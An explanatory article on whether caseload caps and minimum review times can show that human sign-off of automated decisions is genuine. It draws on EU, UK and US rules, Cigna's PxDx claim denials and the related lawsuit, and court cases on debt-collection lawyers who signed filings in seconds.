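# Reviewer Caseload Limits and Minimum Review Times as Tests of Genuine Human Sign-off

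## Why a rule might count cases and minutes to test human sign-off

A caseload cap limits how many cases one person may handle at once or in a set period. A minimum review time requires a reviewer to spend at least a stated time on each case. Regulators and professional bodies have long used such limits in work where haste can do serious harm, such as screening Pap smears for cancer or defending people charged with crimes. Software now scores many job applications, insurance claims and benefit files before a person sees them, and that person may have little left to do but approve the result. Many laws treat the decision differently if the person took a meaningful part in it, and counting cases and minutes is one proposed way to tell whether the person did.

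Nominal sign-off is a human approval that an organisation records although nobody has really examined the case. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found it among employers that use automated recruitment tools. In one case study from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a recruiting manager receives each applicant's answers with a red, amber or green score. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the green applicants, may look at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a human made each one official. Most of the employers it dealt with had believed that their tools only supported decisions, but they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying on the scores when many applications arrived.

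### The legal motive for adding a person

An organisation can want a person in the process for reasons unrelated to better decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person gives explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. If a human is meaningfully involved before the decision takes effect, Article 22 does not apply and the organisation needs none of these exceptions.

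In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber EUR 824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts. The French regulator, CNIL, which worked with the Dutch on the case, explained in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the deactivations counted as automated because of a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

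European regulators warned in their joint guidelines on Article 22, which date from 2017 and 2018, that an organisation cannot escape the article by "fabricating human involvement". The preface to the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) includes this passage.

From 1 January 2027, many employers in California must carry out risk assessments, issue notices and handle opt-outs if they use automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions on matters such as hiring, pay and dismissal. In *California's Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, Argento, Tran-Nguyen and Kelley, lawyers who advise employers there, recommend treating this as a cost-benefit exercise and point out that the rules do not apply to a company that puts adequate human review into the process. This exemption gives employers an incentive to add human review.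 There is nothing improper in the advice, but genuine review takes hours of reviewers' time and nominal sign-off takes almost none, while the paperwork for both can look the same.

Public bodies face a similar choice. The Dutch government told parliament that automated risk selection falls outside the Article 22 ban, subject to conditions, if it affects the person only after manual handling with meaningful human intervention.

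UK employers probably have less reason than before to claim that a human reviewed a decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive scheme built on safeguards, in force from 5 February 2026 and not retroactive. An employer may now let software reject applicants if it applies those safeguards, with tighter limits where the decision draws on special category data such as health. The ICO therefore offers employers a choice between meaningful human involvement in every decision about every candidate and open automation with the safeguards. Employers still have some incentive to claim a human reviewer, because the safeguards also take money and effort.

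### What the standards require of the reviewer

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The regulator's reading of that phrase is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) that it updated on 31 March 2026. For involvement to be meaningful, a human should:

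- assess and review the decision early enough for the review to make a difference;
- be able to influence the result;
- hold the authority, and enough discretion, to change what the system decided;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the ICO expects the reviewer to apply it every time they make a decision about a person. Ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. The organisation should also record how the human took part. This section of the draft contains no figure for minutes per case or cases per reviewer.

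The March text still appears to be a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* gave summer 2026 as the expected date for final guidance, with a statutory code of practice not taking effect until 2027. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still listed "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products", which suggests, but does not confirm, that nothing has replaced the March text.

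Under California's three-part test, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision, review and analyse that output along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The law firm Kegler Brown gives the fuller wording of the first two parts, and Argento and colleagues supply the third. The test closely overlaps with the ICO's criteria and, like them, includes no number.

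These criteria differ in how easily an organisation can prove them. It can document a reviewer's training, discretion and authority with a certificate and a job description before the reviewer opens a file. It is much harder to document whether the reviewer assessed a particular decision and weighed the data behind it, since this happens case by case and mostly in the reviewer's head. The time spent is one of the few visible signs of it. Case counts and minutes are therefore evidence about whether the reviewer examined the case, but not about whether the reviewer had the power to disagree.

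The Dutch authority takes up time directly. Under the heading "Workload", on page 15 of its consultation text of March 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority reasons that the less time an assessor has for a decision, the less meaningful the intervention will be. It then declines to name a figure, on the ground that no ideal unit of time exists and the right amount depends on the context. In place of a figure it gives organisations questions to put to themselves:

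- How much time do assessors usually have for each outcome?
- How does that time relate to the nature of the decision?
- How many assessments do they make on an average day?
- Must they complete a minimum number each day?

A required daily minimum of cases is an output quota set by the employer, the opposite of a cap. The Dutch Data Protection Authority is concerned that assessors working to targets may not have, or may not take, enough time for a well-informed decision. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* dates the final guidance to 23 July 2025. According to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the final version takes account of responses from companies, organisations and experts, so its wording on workload may differ from the March text. The authority has already cited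 the guidance when asking a public body for a compliance plan.

Under a more demanding definition of "meaningful", review time could only partly show whether oversight is genuine. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions. A reviewer could spend an hour on every file and still fail that standard. The EDPS also argues that when a human accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process in effect becomes automated. This tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking is called automation bias. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so it does not change what Article 22 requires, but it identifies a failure that ample review time would not prevent.

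### Caps, minimum times, ratios and disclosures

Lawmakers who want to put numbers on human capacity can choose from four kinds of rule: a caseload cap, a minimum review time, a staffing ratio and a staffing disclosure.

A caseload cap limits how many cases a reviewer handles and lets the reviewer decide how much time to spend on each. That suits work in which some files take five minutes and others take a day. But the cap does not require the reviewer to use the time available. A reviewer with a cap of 40 files a day can sign all 40 in one morning.

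A minimum review time closes that gap, at least formally. But the minimum is the same for easy and hard files unless the rule sorts cases by difficulty, and a reviewer can comply by leaving a file open while doing something else.

A staffing ratio ties the number of people to the volume of work or to the number of machines they supervise. The usual example is China's national guidelines on autonomous vehicles, which are commonly described as calling for at least one remote safety operator for every three robotaxis. That figure needs checking against the official text before it is relied on. If it is right, each hour a vehicle spends on the road comes with at least 20 minutes of operator time on average, but that average offers little assurance when two vehicles need help at once. These operators watch over a process and step in when needed, whereas a claims reviewer signs individual decisions,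 so the ratio does not apply directly to sign-off.

A legislature can also require enough staff without specifying a number. The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive, as commonly described, requires digital labour platforms to have "sufficient human resources" to oversee automated decisions about their workers. Whoever enforces such a duty has to decide what is sufficient, and would need some measure of time per decision to do so.

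In a staffing disclosure, the organisation reports how many reviewers it employs and how many cases they sign, so outsiders can calculate the average caseload. This may be the most useful of the four for exposing nominal sign-off, because it sets no limit and nobody has to settle on the correct caseload in advance. It works only if the reported figures are true.

### What the division can and cannot prove

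The division itself is simple:

**available minutes per case = 60 × reviewers × hours each ÷ cases**

The hours and the cases must cover the same period. Suppose four reviewers each work seven hours in a day and together sign 8,400 claims. They have 1,680 minutes between them, or 12 seconds per claim. The period matters more for a cap on open cases. A caseworker with 15 open cases and 120 working hours a month has eight hours per case each month, and the total for a case depends on how many months it stays open.

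Dividing the reviewers' working hours by the number of claims they signed gives the maximum average time they could have spent on each claim. The actual average will be lower if the working day included breaks, meetings or delays from a slow computer. An investigator who lacks timing data for individual files can still establish this maximum from payroll hours and a count of signatures, if both are accurate.

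The ceiling also limits how many cases can have had a proper review. If an adequate review takes at least *m* minutes, the reviewers can have given one to no more than the total minutes available divided by *m*. The largest possible share of cases is the average time available per case divided by *m*. If each of the 8,400 claims comes with 600 words of notes and a reviewer reads 300 words a minute, reading alone takes two minutes per claim. The team can then have read at most 840 files in full, a tenth of the total, so at least 7,560 of the approvals went out without a full reading, however diligent the reviewers were. Critics of the US health insurer Cigna reasoned similarly from a reported average of 1.2 seconds per denial.

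The result then depends on *m*, and an organisation may have a good explanation for a small figure. A nurse or a clerk may already have worked through the files, and those hours may count too if that person had a real part in the decision. Or each case may have depended on one fact that a trained reviewer can check in seconds. The ICO also accepts that some systems make no decision of their own and merely apply a simple rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a business accepts. An outsider can check each of these explanations against the files. The Dutch authority's refusal to name a universal unit of time makes sense because the shortest adequate review differs between, for example, a missing certificate and a fraud allegation. But an organisation cannot concede that a case needs two minutes of reading and also claim that a team with 12 seconds per case read them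 all.

A high average review time does not show that every case got a genuine review. If a recruiting manager like the one in the ICO's case study has ten hours for 300 applications, the average is two minutes each, which might pass for a quick but real look. But if the manager spends nine minutes on each of the 60 applicants the software rated green, one hour remains for the 240 it marked down, or 15 seconds each. Because the ICO applies its criteria to every decision about a person, the two-minute average is no defence for those rejections.

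Uber told Reuters that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low customer ratings in 2021. One employee working 1,600 hours that year could have spent more than 12 hours on each case. The Dutch authority nevertheless found that a computer had permanently deactivated some low-rated drivers without human involvement. Uber denies this, and the only way to settle the dispute is to establish who, if anyone, opened the files.

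## Cigna's doctors and 1.2 seconds per denial

The figure of 1.2 seconds comes from a March 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, whose reporters had seen internal Cigna records and interviewed former executives and doctors. Cigna covered or administered health plans for 18 million people. The records concerned PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", a system that picked out claims to deny and passed them to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

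### How a claim became a denial

PxDx handles bills for treatment that the patient has already had. Cigna and its former staff agree on most of the steps:

1. Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures and, for each one, the diagnoses that justify it. For a vitamin D test, Cigna accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes.
2. The patient's doctor sends in a bill with a code for the procedure and a code for the diagnosis.
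3. Software compares the two codes with the list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If they do not match, the software sends the claim to a medical director.
5. The medical director signs the denials electronically, in batches.
6. Cigna notifies the treating doctor, who can resubmit the bill with another diagnosis code or appeal.

Cigna and its former employees disagree about the fifth step. Former employees told ProPublica that the medical directors saw no patient records and used no medical judgment. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who said it took ten seconds to do 50 claims. Cigna told the reporters it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details.

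The step had to be quick to save money. Ordinarily, a nurse screens the claim and a medical director reviews it, and former executives said that a denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process this way. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed the system, said Cigna had found it less expensive to pay for cheap tests than to review them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Officials estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. An ordinary review would have cost more than that, so the change would save money only if reviewers spent almost no time on each file.

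### What the counts establish

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours for all the doctors combined, or two and a half 40-hour weeks of work for one person.

ProPublica attributes the 1.2-second average to company documents and does not explain how Cigna measured it, so the figure may have covered only the final click. The same documents also give the number of claims per doctor, which supports the case against the reviews without relying on the timing.

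One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. Even with no other duties, a doctor working 160 hours that month would have had at most 9.6 seconds per claim. If reading a file took two minutes, the doctor could have read 4,800 files, or 8 per cent of the total. The other 55,200 claims were denied without such a reading, regardless of the review times recorded.

A few doctors also did much of the work. The same doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February, and two colleagues denied more than 80,000 and more than 63,000, for a combined total of about 264,000. If they also worked full time, the two colleagues had at most about 14 and 18 seconds per claim.

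These calculations treat the counts as denials. The counts come from a spreadsheet that lists medical directors beside a column headed "PxDx", which former Cigna doctors said showed total denials. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the figures. If the column also included approved claims, the number of denials would be lower, but the time available for each case would be the same.

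Muney said that PxDx claims are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that", which rules out the innocent explanation for a count this high, that someone else had already worked through the files. He also said that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors. At two minutes a claim, 300,000 claims would take 10,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 31 doctors.

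### Cigna's defence

Cigna published its answer on 27 July 2023, three days after patients sued it in California. The press release from Cigna (2023) and the longer statement on its website make these points:

- PxDx speeds up payment to doctors. It automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims it checks, and its denials are less than 1 per cent of all Cigna's claims.
- It covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening, which the plans cover only for specific diagnoses.
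- Nobody loses treatment, because the check comes afterwards. Most patients pay nothing extra, since a provider in Cigna's network should not bill them for the refused amount.
- The software sorts codes and involves no algorithm or artificial intelligence.
- Medicare's administrators and other insurers use similar processes. Medicare denies a mismatched claim administratively, whereas at Cigna a medical director reviews it and will discuss it with the treating doctor.
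- The savings go to Cigna's clients, and its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

Cigna also said that mismatched claims went to a physician for individual review, with no more than 50 sent at a time, according to Becker's report *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. This part of the defence is the most relevant to sign-off, but it does little to change the time available for each claim. At 50 per batch, 60,000 denials a month make 1,200 batches, so a doctor who did nothing else would have eight minutes for each batch. The batch limit also doesn't cap a doctor's caseload, since the doctor can open the next batch as soon as the last one is signed.

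The claim about speeding up payment does not fit the nerve test, though it may well be true of the 94 per cent. According to the internal presentation that ProPublica saw, Cigna paid for that test for all conditions without review before the change. Adding it to the list could not have made those payments faster, and the officials expected thousands of new refusals. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who was not involved in developing PxDx, likewise concluded that the system as a whole meant Cigna had stopped paying claims it used to pay.

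Some of the other points are about money and have little bearing on whether a doctor decided anything. It may matter a lot to patients that most of them owe nothing extra, but Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, got a $350 bill for a vitamin D test. ProPublica found that medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases. A scorecard is a weaker incentive than an output quota, but it lets doctors know that the company is tracking their speed.

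Cigna's best argument is that its doctors may have had nothing to judge. Suppose a plan covers a chemical peel for only ten listed diagnoses, and the bill gives an eleventh. The rule then requires a denial, and a doctor who studied the file for an hour would have to reach the same answer. Whoever wrote the list had already made the medical judgment. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* describes a court filing in which Cigna relied on Muney's statement that PxDx cheaply identified claims the company had a right to deny.

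A batch approval can be proper on those terms, but only if the list is exhaustive and the codes capture everything relevant. Van Terheyden's case suggests that the codes did not always do so. His doctor ordered the test because of bone pain, and the result confirmed a deficiency. Cigna denied the claim through PxDx, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified. A doctor's reading changed the decision in this case, but one reversal does not give an error rate, and appeals would reveal few of the errors because Cigna itself estimated that only 5 per cent of patients would appeal.

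Presenting a purely mechanical refusal as a doctor's finding is also a problem. If the rule settles everything, the company could call the decision automatic and drop the signature, as Cigna says Medicare does. The letter telling van Terheyden that the test was not "medically necessary" carried a medical director's signature. Cigna (2025) has since admitted, in its formal answer to the California lawsuit, that it used PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, though it still denies that PxDx is an algorithm.

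### What the court in Sacramento decided

By June 2024 the lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, had six plaintiffs, who sought to represent everyone whose claims Cigna had refused through PxDx. Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) took the 300,000 denials and the 1.2 seconds from ProPublica and alleged that doctors signed "hundreds or thousands at a time". Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on that request in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed on 31 March. In such a ruling, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law.

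Three of the six plaintiffs could not show that Cigna had used PxDx on their claims. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient, and that no such letter existed for these three. They argued that Cigna often hides its use of the system but offered no evidence, and the judge found no genuine dispute on the point. A patient with an ordinary denial letter has little way to find out how long anyone looked at the claim.

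The complaint made three legal claims, two of them under ERISA, the federal law that governs benefit plans offered by private employers.

| Claim | Result on 31 March 2025 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of the refused benefits (ERISA) | Dismissed for all six, with permission to amend | The plaintiffs did not identify plan terms that entitled them to payment |
| Breach of fiduciary duty (ERISA) | Survived for Dababneh, Rentsch and Abbas | The plan promised a medical director's decision |
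| Unfair competition (California) | Survived for Dababneh and Abbas; too late for Rentsch | State law reserves medical-necessity denials for licensed professionals |

The second claim concerned the wording of Cigna's plans, which, according to the complaint, say that determinations of medical necessity are made "by a Medical Director". Cigna replied that the complaint describes doctors issuing the denials, so it had followed the plans. Drozd assumed, without deciding, that Cigna was entitled to the most deferential standard, under which a court rejects a plan administrator's reading only if it conflicts with the plan's plain language. He held that Cigna's reading, which would let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", did conflict with that language.

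The plaintiffs lost their claim for benefits because they had not shown that the plans owed them the money. They could still seek an injunction requiring Cigna to change how it handles claims, on the theory that it had promised a doctor's decision and delivered something else. Because that theory does not depend on whether the denial was correct, a patient whose test the plan did not cover could bring the same complaint. A company's promise that a particular person will decide also weakens the argument that there was nothing to judge.

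The third claim concerned California's Health and Safety Code, which allows only a licensed physician or a competent licensed health professional to deny a request on grounds of medical necessity. Cigna again pointed to its medical directors. The judge answered that, on the facts alleged, a doctor could not even oversee the algorithm at an average of 1.2 seconds per request. He did not set a minimum review time, and did not need to, because he used the average only as evidence that no professional had made the decision.

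No court has found that the 1.2-second figure is accurate. In its May 2025 answer, Cigna denied both the paragraph of the complaint that contains the figure and the allegation that doctors never opened the files. It offered no figure of its own.

The case is still at the evidence stage. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by 24 August 2026, when the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). It proposes new dates for the briefs on class certification, the step that decides whether the plaintiffs may sue on behalf of everyone affected. The plaintiffs would file on 29 October 2026, Cigna would respond by 11 January 2027, and the plaintiffs would reply by 15 March. The trial would stay on 30 November 2027, the date set by an earlier order. The new dates need the judge's approval, and no later filing appears to have become public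 by early October 2026.

The stipulation names only Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch as plaintiffs, so the California claim would depend on Dababneh. The parties are sharing witnesses with *Snyder v. Cigna*, a second proposed class action over PxDx in Connecticut. Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023) dates that case to November 2023. If Cigna kept logs of which files the doctors opened and for how long, those logs would be better evidence than any average.

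### What state legislatures have required since

Before the lawsuit, officials doubted that existing law allowed this kind of review. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica it was hard to imagine that a review lasting seconds could satisfy the state's requirement of a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". The Maryland Insurance Administration said that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty meeting the state's rules.

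Several states have since passed laws on software and medical denials, the best known being California's SB 1120, Arizona's HB 2175 and Maryland's HB 820. As commonly summarised, none of the three sets a caseload cap or a minimum review time. They specify who must decide and, to varying degrees, what that person must consider. These summaries need checking against the enacted texts before anyone relies on them.

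California's law, which took effect in January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

Arizona's law, which applies from July 2026, requires the insurer's medical director to individually review a denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The last requirement would probably make Cigna's argument over the word "algorithm" irrelevant, because a list of codes is also a source.

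Maryland's law, in force since October 2025, focuses more on the software. The software must use the individual patient's history and circumstances, may not rely solely on group data, and may not deny care itself.

Texas went further with SB 815 in 2025, which bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, even in part. Nebraska's milder LB 77 prevents AI from being the sole basis for a medical necessity denial. Neither law is known to set a numeric caseload limit or minimum review time.

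ERISA, a federal law, limits the reach of all these statutes. It generally overrides state laws that relate to employer plans, except those that regulate insurance. Drozd held that California's older rule on licensed professionals falls within this exception, partly because it prevents insurers from selling cheaper cover without professional review. He examined only that provision, so a newer statute would need its own analysis. The exception does not help workers whose employer pays claims from its own funds and hires a company such as Cigna only to administer them.

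A count of cases is more useful as evidence when the law lists what a reviewer must consider, even if it sets no caseload limit or minimum review time. If a rule only requires a doctor to issue the denial, an insurer can argue that a click is enough. California's newer wording requires the doctor to consider the patient's clinical history, which nobody can do for 60,000 patients in a month at 9.6 seconds each.

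## Debt-collection lawyers who signed lawsuits in seconds

By the time ProPublica published Cigna's figures, US judges had spent 30 years on a similar problem with debt-collection lawyers, who put their names to letters and lawsuits that software and clerks had prepared. The cases arise under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA), a 1977 federal law that forbids debt collectors, including lawyers who regularly collect debts, from misleading people. The FDCPA sets no minimum time for a lawyer to spend on a file, but a lawyer's signature can violate it by falsely implying that a lawyer has considered the case.

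### What a lawyer's signature implies

Courts call the requirement meaningful attorney involvement. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, federal judge Kevin McNulty (2014) traced its development through earlier cases about collection letters. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a collection company sent about a million letters a year for a magazine publisher, including one to a woman who owed $9.42. Her letter carried a copy of the signature of a lawyer who had approved the wording and the computer procedure but had not looked at her file. The federal appeals court in New York held that the letter was misleading because the signature implied that the lawyer had formed an opinion about her case.

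In *Avila v. Rubin* (1996), another appeals court reasoned that debtors feel more pressure when they hear from an attorney. Such a debtor "knows the price of poker has just gone up", the court wrote, and a collector who wants that effect must get a lawyer professionally involved in the file.

*Nielson v. Dickerson* (2002) comes closer to the modern problem of a person approving a machine's output. The lawyer did look at nearly every account, but only for a few seconds each, after his firm's computers had checked the data. The judges called this a "veneer" of compliance because he looked for gaps and errors in the data but never assessed whether anyone owed the debt. They treated the short review time as a sign that the review was cursory.

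Under this doctrine a debtor can win even if the debt is real and the amount is correct, because the wrong is the false impression that a lawyer reviewed the case. Similarly, Cigna's patients did not have to prove that their plans covered the test to complain that no medical director had reviewed their claims.

### Four seconds for Daniel Bock

Midland Funding, a company that buys unpaid debts, claimed that Daniel Bock owed $8,021.57 on a credit card. It hired Pressler and Pressler, a New Jersey law firm where lawyers took part only in the last step of preparing a lawsuit. Staff and software checked that the debtor was alive, was not bankrupt and had a valid address, and that the deadline for suing had not passed. Other staff filled in a standard complaint and put it in an electronic queue for Ralph Gulko, the firm's only lawyer approving complaints in New Jersey. He saw the draft on one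 screen and a summary of the client's data on another. If the two matched and he saw no warning flags, he typed "GD", for "good", and the software added his signature.

Computer records showed that Gulko had Bock's file open for four seconds on 20 October 2011. He reviewed 673 complaints that day and approved all but 10. McNulty accepted that firms may automate this work and that reasonable people can disagree about how much review is enough, but he ruled that "a four-second scan" was too little.

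The case shows that a reviewer may spend far less time on each complaint than the caseload allows. In an eight-hour day, 673 complaints leave an average of at most 43 seconds each, more than ten times the time Gulko spent on Bock's. If every complaint took four seconds, Gulko finished all 673 in about 45 minutes.

Pressler argued that consumer debt cases are simple, that its staff had already checked the file and that nothing in the complaint was false. McNulty answered that the earlier checks covered only basic details and warning flags. No person or computer at the firm had looked at Bock's card agreement or the document that transferred the debt to Midland, yet the complaint's first allegation was that Midland owned the account. Gulko could not have reached a good-faith belief in that allegation by checking that two screens matched.

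McNulty held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has drafted or carefully reviewed it and has made a reasonable inquiry, enough to form a good-faith belief that the facts and the law support the claim. He set no minimum review time. He added that the four seconds might have mattered less if the lawyer had some other way of learning what the agreement or the transfer said and had used it.

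Pressler appealed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Federal Trade Commission, the two agencies that enforce the FDCPA, backed Bock. They argued that four seconds was too little "under any conceivable standard" (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case*, 2015). The appeals court set the judgment aside on 27 July 2016 (Burr & Forman, *Third Circuit Remands Meaningful Attorney Review FDCPA Decision*, 2016) without ruling on that argument. It told the district court to consider whether Bock had suffered the kind of injury required to sue in federal court. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr, the Supreme Court had clarified that requirement after McNulty's ruling.

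In 2017 the district court ruled that the lack of a lawyer's involvement was itself a concrete injury and upheld the judgment for Bock, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Court Finds Lack of Attorney Meaningful Involvement Sufficient for Article III Standing* (2017). The finding about the four seconds therefore has the authority of a trial court decision.

### One lawyer and 138,000 lawsuits

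Two weeks after McNulty's ruling, the CFPB sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia firm that had filed more than 350,000 collection suits in five years with 8 to 16 lawyers at a time. The CFPB alleged in its complaint, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, P.C.* (2014), that one lawyer signed about 138,000 suits in 2009 and 2010, or roughly 1,300 a week. In a 40-hour week, that leaves at most 1 minute 51 seconds per suit. The CFPB also alleged that the firm expected its lawyers to spend no more than a minute on each suit, and that they checked mainly for spelling and grammar.

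According to the complaint, the firm dropped more than 40,000 suits after serving them, about 11 per cent of the total, and debtors who hired lawyers were almost four times more likely to have their cases dismissed. This suggests that nobody had checked beforehand whether the firm could prove these debts. A more innocent explanation is that proving a small contested debt can cost more than the debt is worth.

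Legal News (2014) reported that the firm "strongly" denied the allegations. The case settled at the end of 2015, so the figures were never tested at trial. According to Collection Advisor's *CFPB vs Hanna Settled in $3.1 Million Consent Order*, the firm and its principal partners agreed to pay $3.1 million in penalties, stop the deceptive filings and change how their lawyers worked.

The CFPB also accused Hanna of using sworn statements from people who claimed personal knowledge of debts but did not have it. Bloomberg News, in a report relayed by the American Bankruptcy Institute, called the firm's methods the latest twist on robo-signing. The term dates from 2010, when it emerged that mortgage company employees had been signing foreclosure affidavits in bulk. In the best-known example, an employee of the lender GMAC reportedly testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or about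 one a minute in full-time work.

Five large mortgage companies settled with the federal government and 49 states in 2012 for about $25 billion. The settlement's servicing standards, as usually summarised, require anyone who signs an affidavit to have reviewed the evidence personally, and they forbid volume-based pay that encourages haste. They are not known to set a minimum review time. Robo-signing was easier to prove than a lack of attorney involvement, because people who sign affidavits swear that they know the facts. A signer who admits to not having read the file therefore admits that the statement is false.

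### Why Weltman's lawyers counted as involved

After a four-day trial, the CFPB lost its case against Weltman, Weinberg & Reis, an Ohio firm, over letters demanding payment. The firm sent 4.2 million of these letters between July 2011 and October 2017. It did not require a lawyer to look at an account before a letter went out, and its lawyers formed no view on whether the particular debt was valid. If the 20 to 25 lawyers in its consumer collections department had done nothing else for those six years, they could have given each letter about four minutes. That maximum is far higher than Gulko's, even though a typical letter may have gone out without any lawyer looking at the account.

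The trial judge, Donald Nugent (2018), in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Weltman, Weinberg & Reis Co., L.P.A*, wrote that there is "no specific test" for meaningful involvement and that the answer depends on all the circumstances. What persuaded him was the work the lawyers did before any letter went out:

- They investigated the creditors, negotiated the contracts and obtained warranties that the debts were valid.
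- They examined samples of account documents, including how creditors calculated interest and whether the time limit for suing had passed.
- They set the criteria for removing accounts that should not get a letter, such as those of debtors who had died.
- They wrote the letter templates and the staff policies, and they enforced the policies.

A lawyer also had to review the individual account before the firm could file a lawsuit.

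An advisory jury, whose answers do not bind the judge, had found that the letter was misleading in some way but that the CFPB had not proved a lack of meaningful attorney involvement. Nugent accepted the second finding and rejected the first. He also held that the CFPB had not shown that mentioning attorneys affected anyone's decision to pay. The agency's expert had surveyed 634 people. Of those who saw Weltman's letter, 40 per cent thought a lawyer had reviewed the account, compared with 20 per cent of those who saw a version offering "collection services". Nugent did not find the expert credible, partly because the survey did not define "reviewed".

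The result is hard to reconcile with *Clomon*, in which the lawyer had also approved the wording and the procedure, and lost. But Weltman's lawyers did far more than that, and their letters carried the firm's name with no individual lawyer's signature. Judge Nugent, in Ohio, also had no duty to follow an appeals court in New York.

A company that automates decisions could cite *Weltman* to argue that its experts take part in each decision by writing the rules, as Cigna's did when they listed the diagnoses that justify each test. The argument is stronger for a letter that isn't presented as anyone's opinion than for a denial signed by a named doctor. It would also fail under the ICO's draft guidance, which calls for human involvement in each decision about a person.

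### The safe harbour that the CFPB abandoned

The CFPB tried to define meaningful involvement in its 2019 proposal for new debt-collection rules. It offered lawyers a safe harbour that would protect them from this kind of claim over a court filing if they drafted or reviewed the filing, personally reviewed the information behind it, and concluded that the facts and the law supported it. The proposal set no minimum review time or caseload cap.

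Two earlier CFPB settlements with law firms specified the documents that a lawyer must have and read before suing. The proposal seemed somewhat less strict than these settlements, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The CFPB's Final Collections Rule* (2020). Consumer advocates and several US senators objected for that reason.

Most collection lawyers also opposed the safe harbour. They argued that courts had invented the doctrine, that judges and states should regulate legal practice, and that lawsuits over the safe harbour would force firms to disclose confidential work. NCBA, an association of creditors' lawyers, complained that the provision in essence regulated how lawyers represent their clients. In its final rule, the CFPB (2020) concluded that neither its proposed wording nor any alternative would make the standard clearer, and dropped the safe harbour. NCBA's *CFPB Publishes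 Final Rule on Debt Collection Practices* called this "a major victory for the debt collection bar". The doctrine still survived, because the CFPB maintained that it had a valid basis in the FDCPA.

In the same rulemaking, the CFPB did use a number for telephone calls, first proposing a flat limit of seven a week about each debt. When it proposed the limit, it argued that a fixed number would give collectors certainty, reduce litigation and make violations easier for consumers to spot. It also acknowledged that a collector could make all seven calls in rapid succession without breaking the limit. Under the final rule, a collector who exceeds the limit is only presumed to have broken the law and can present facts to the contrary.

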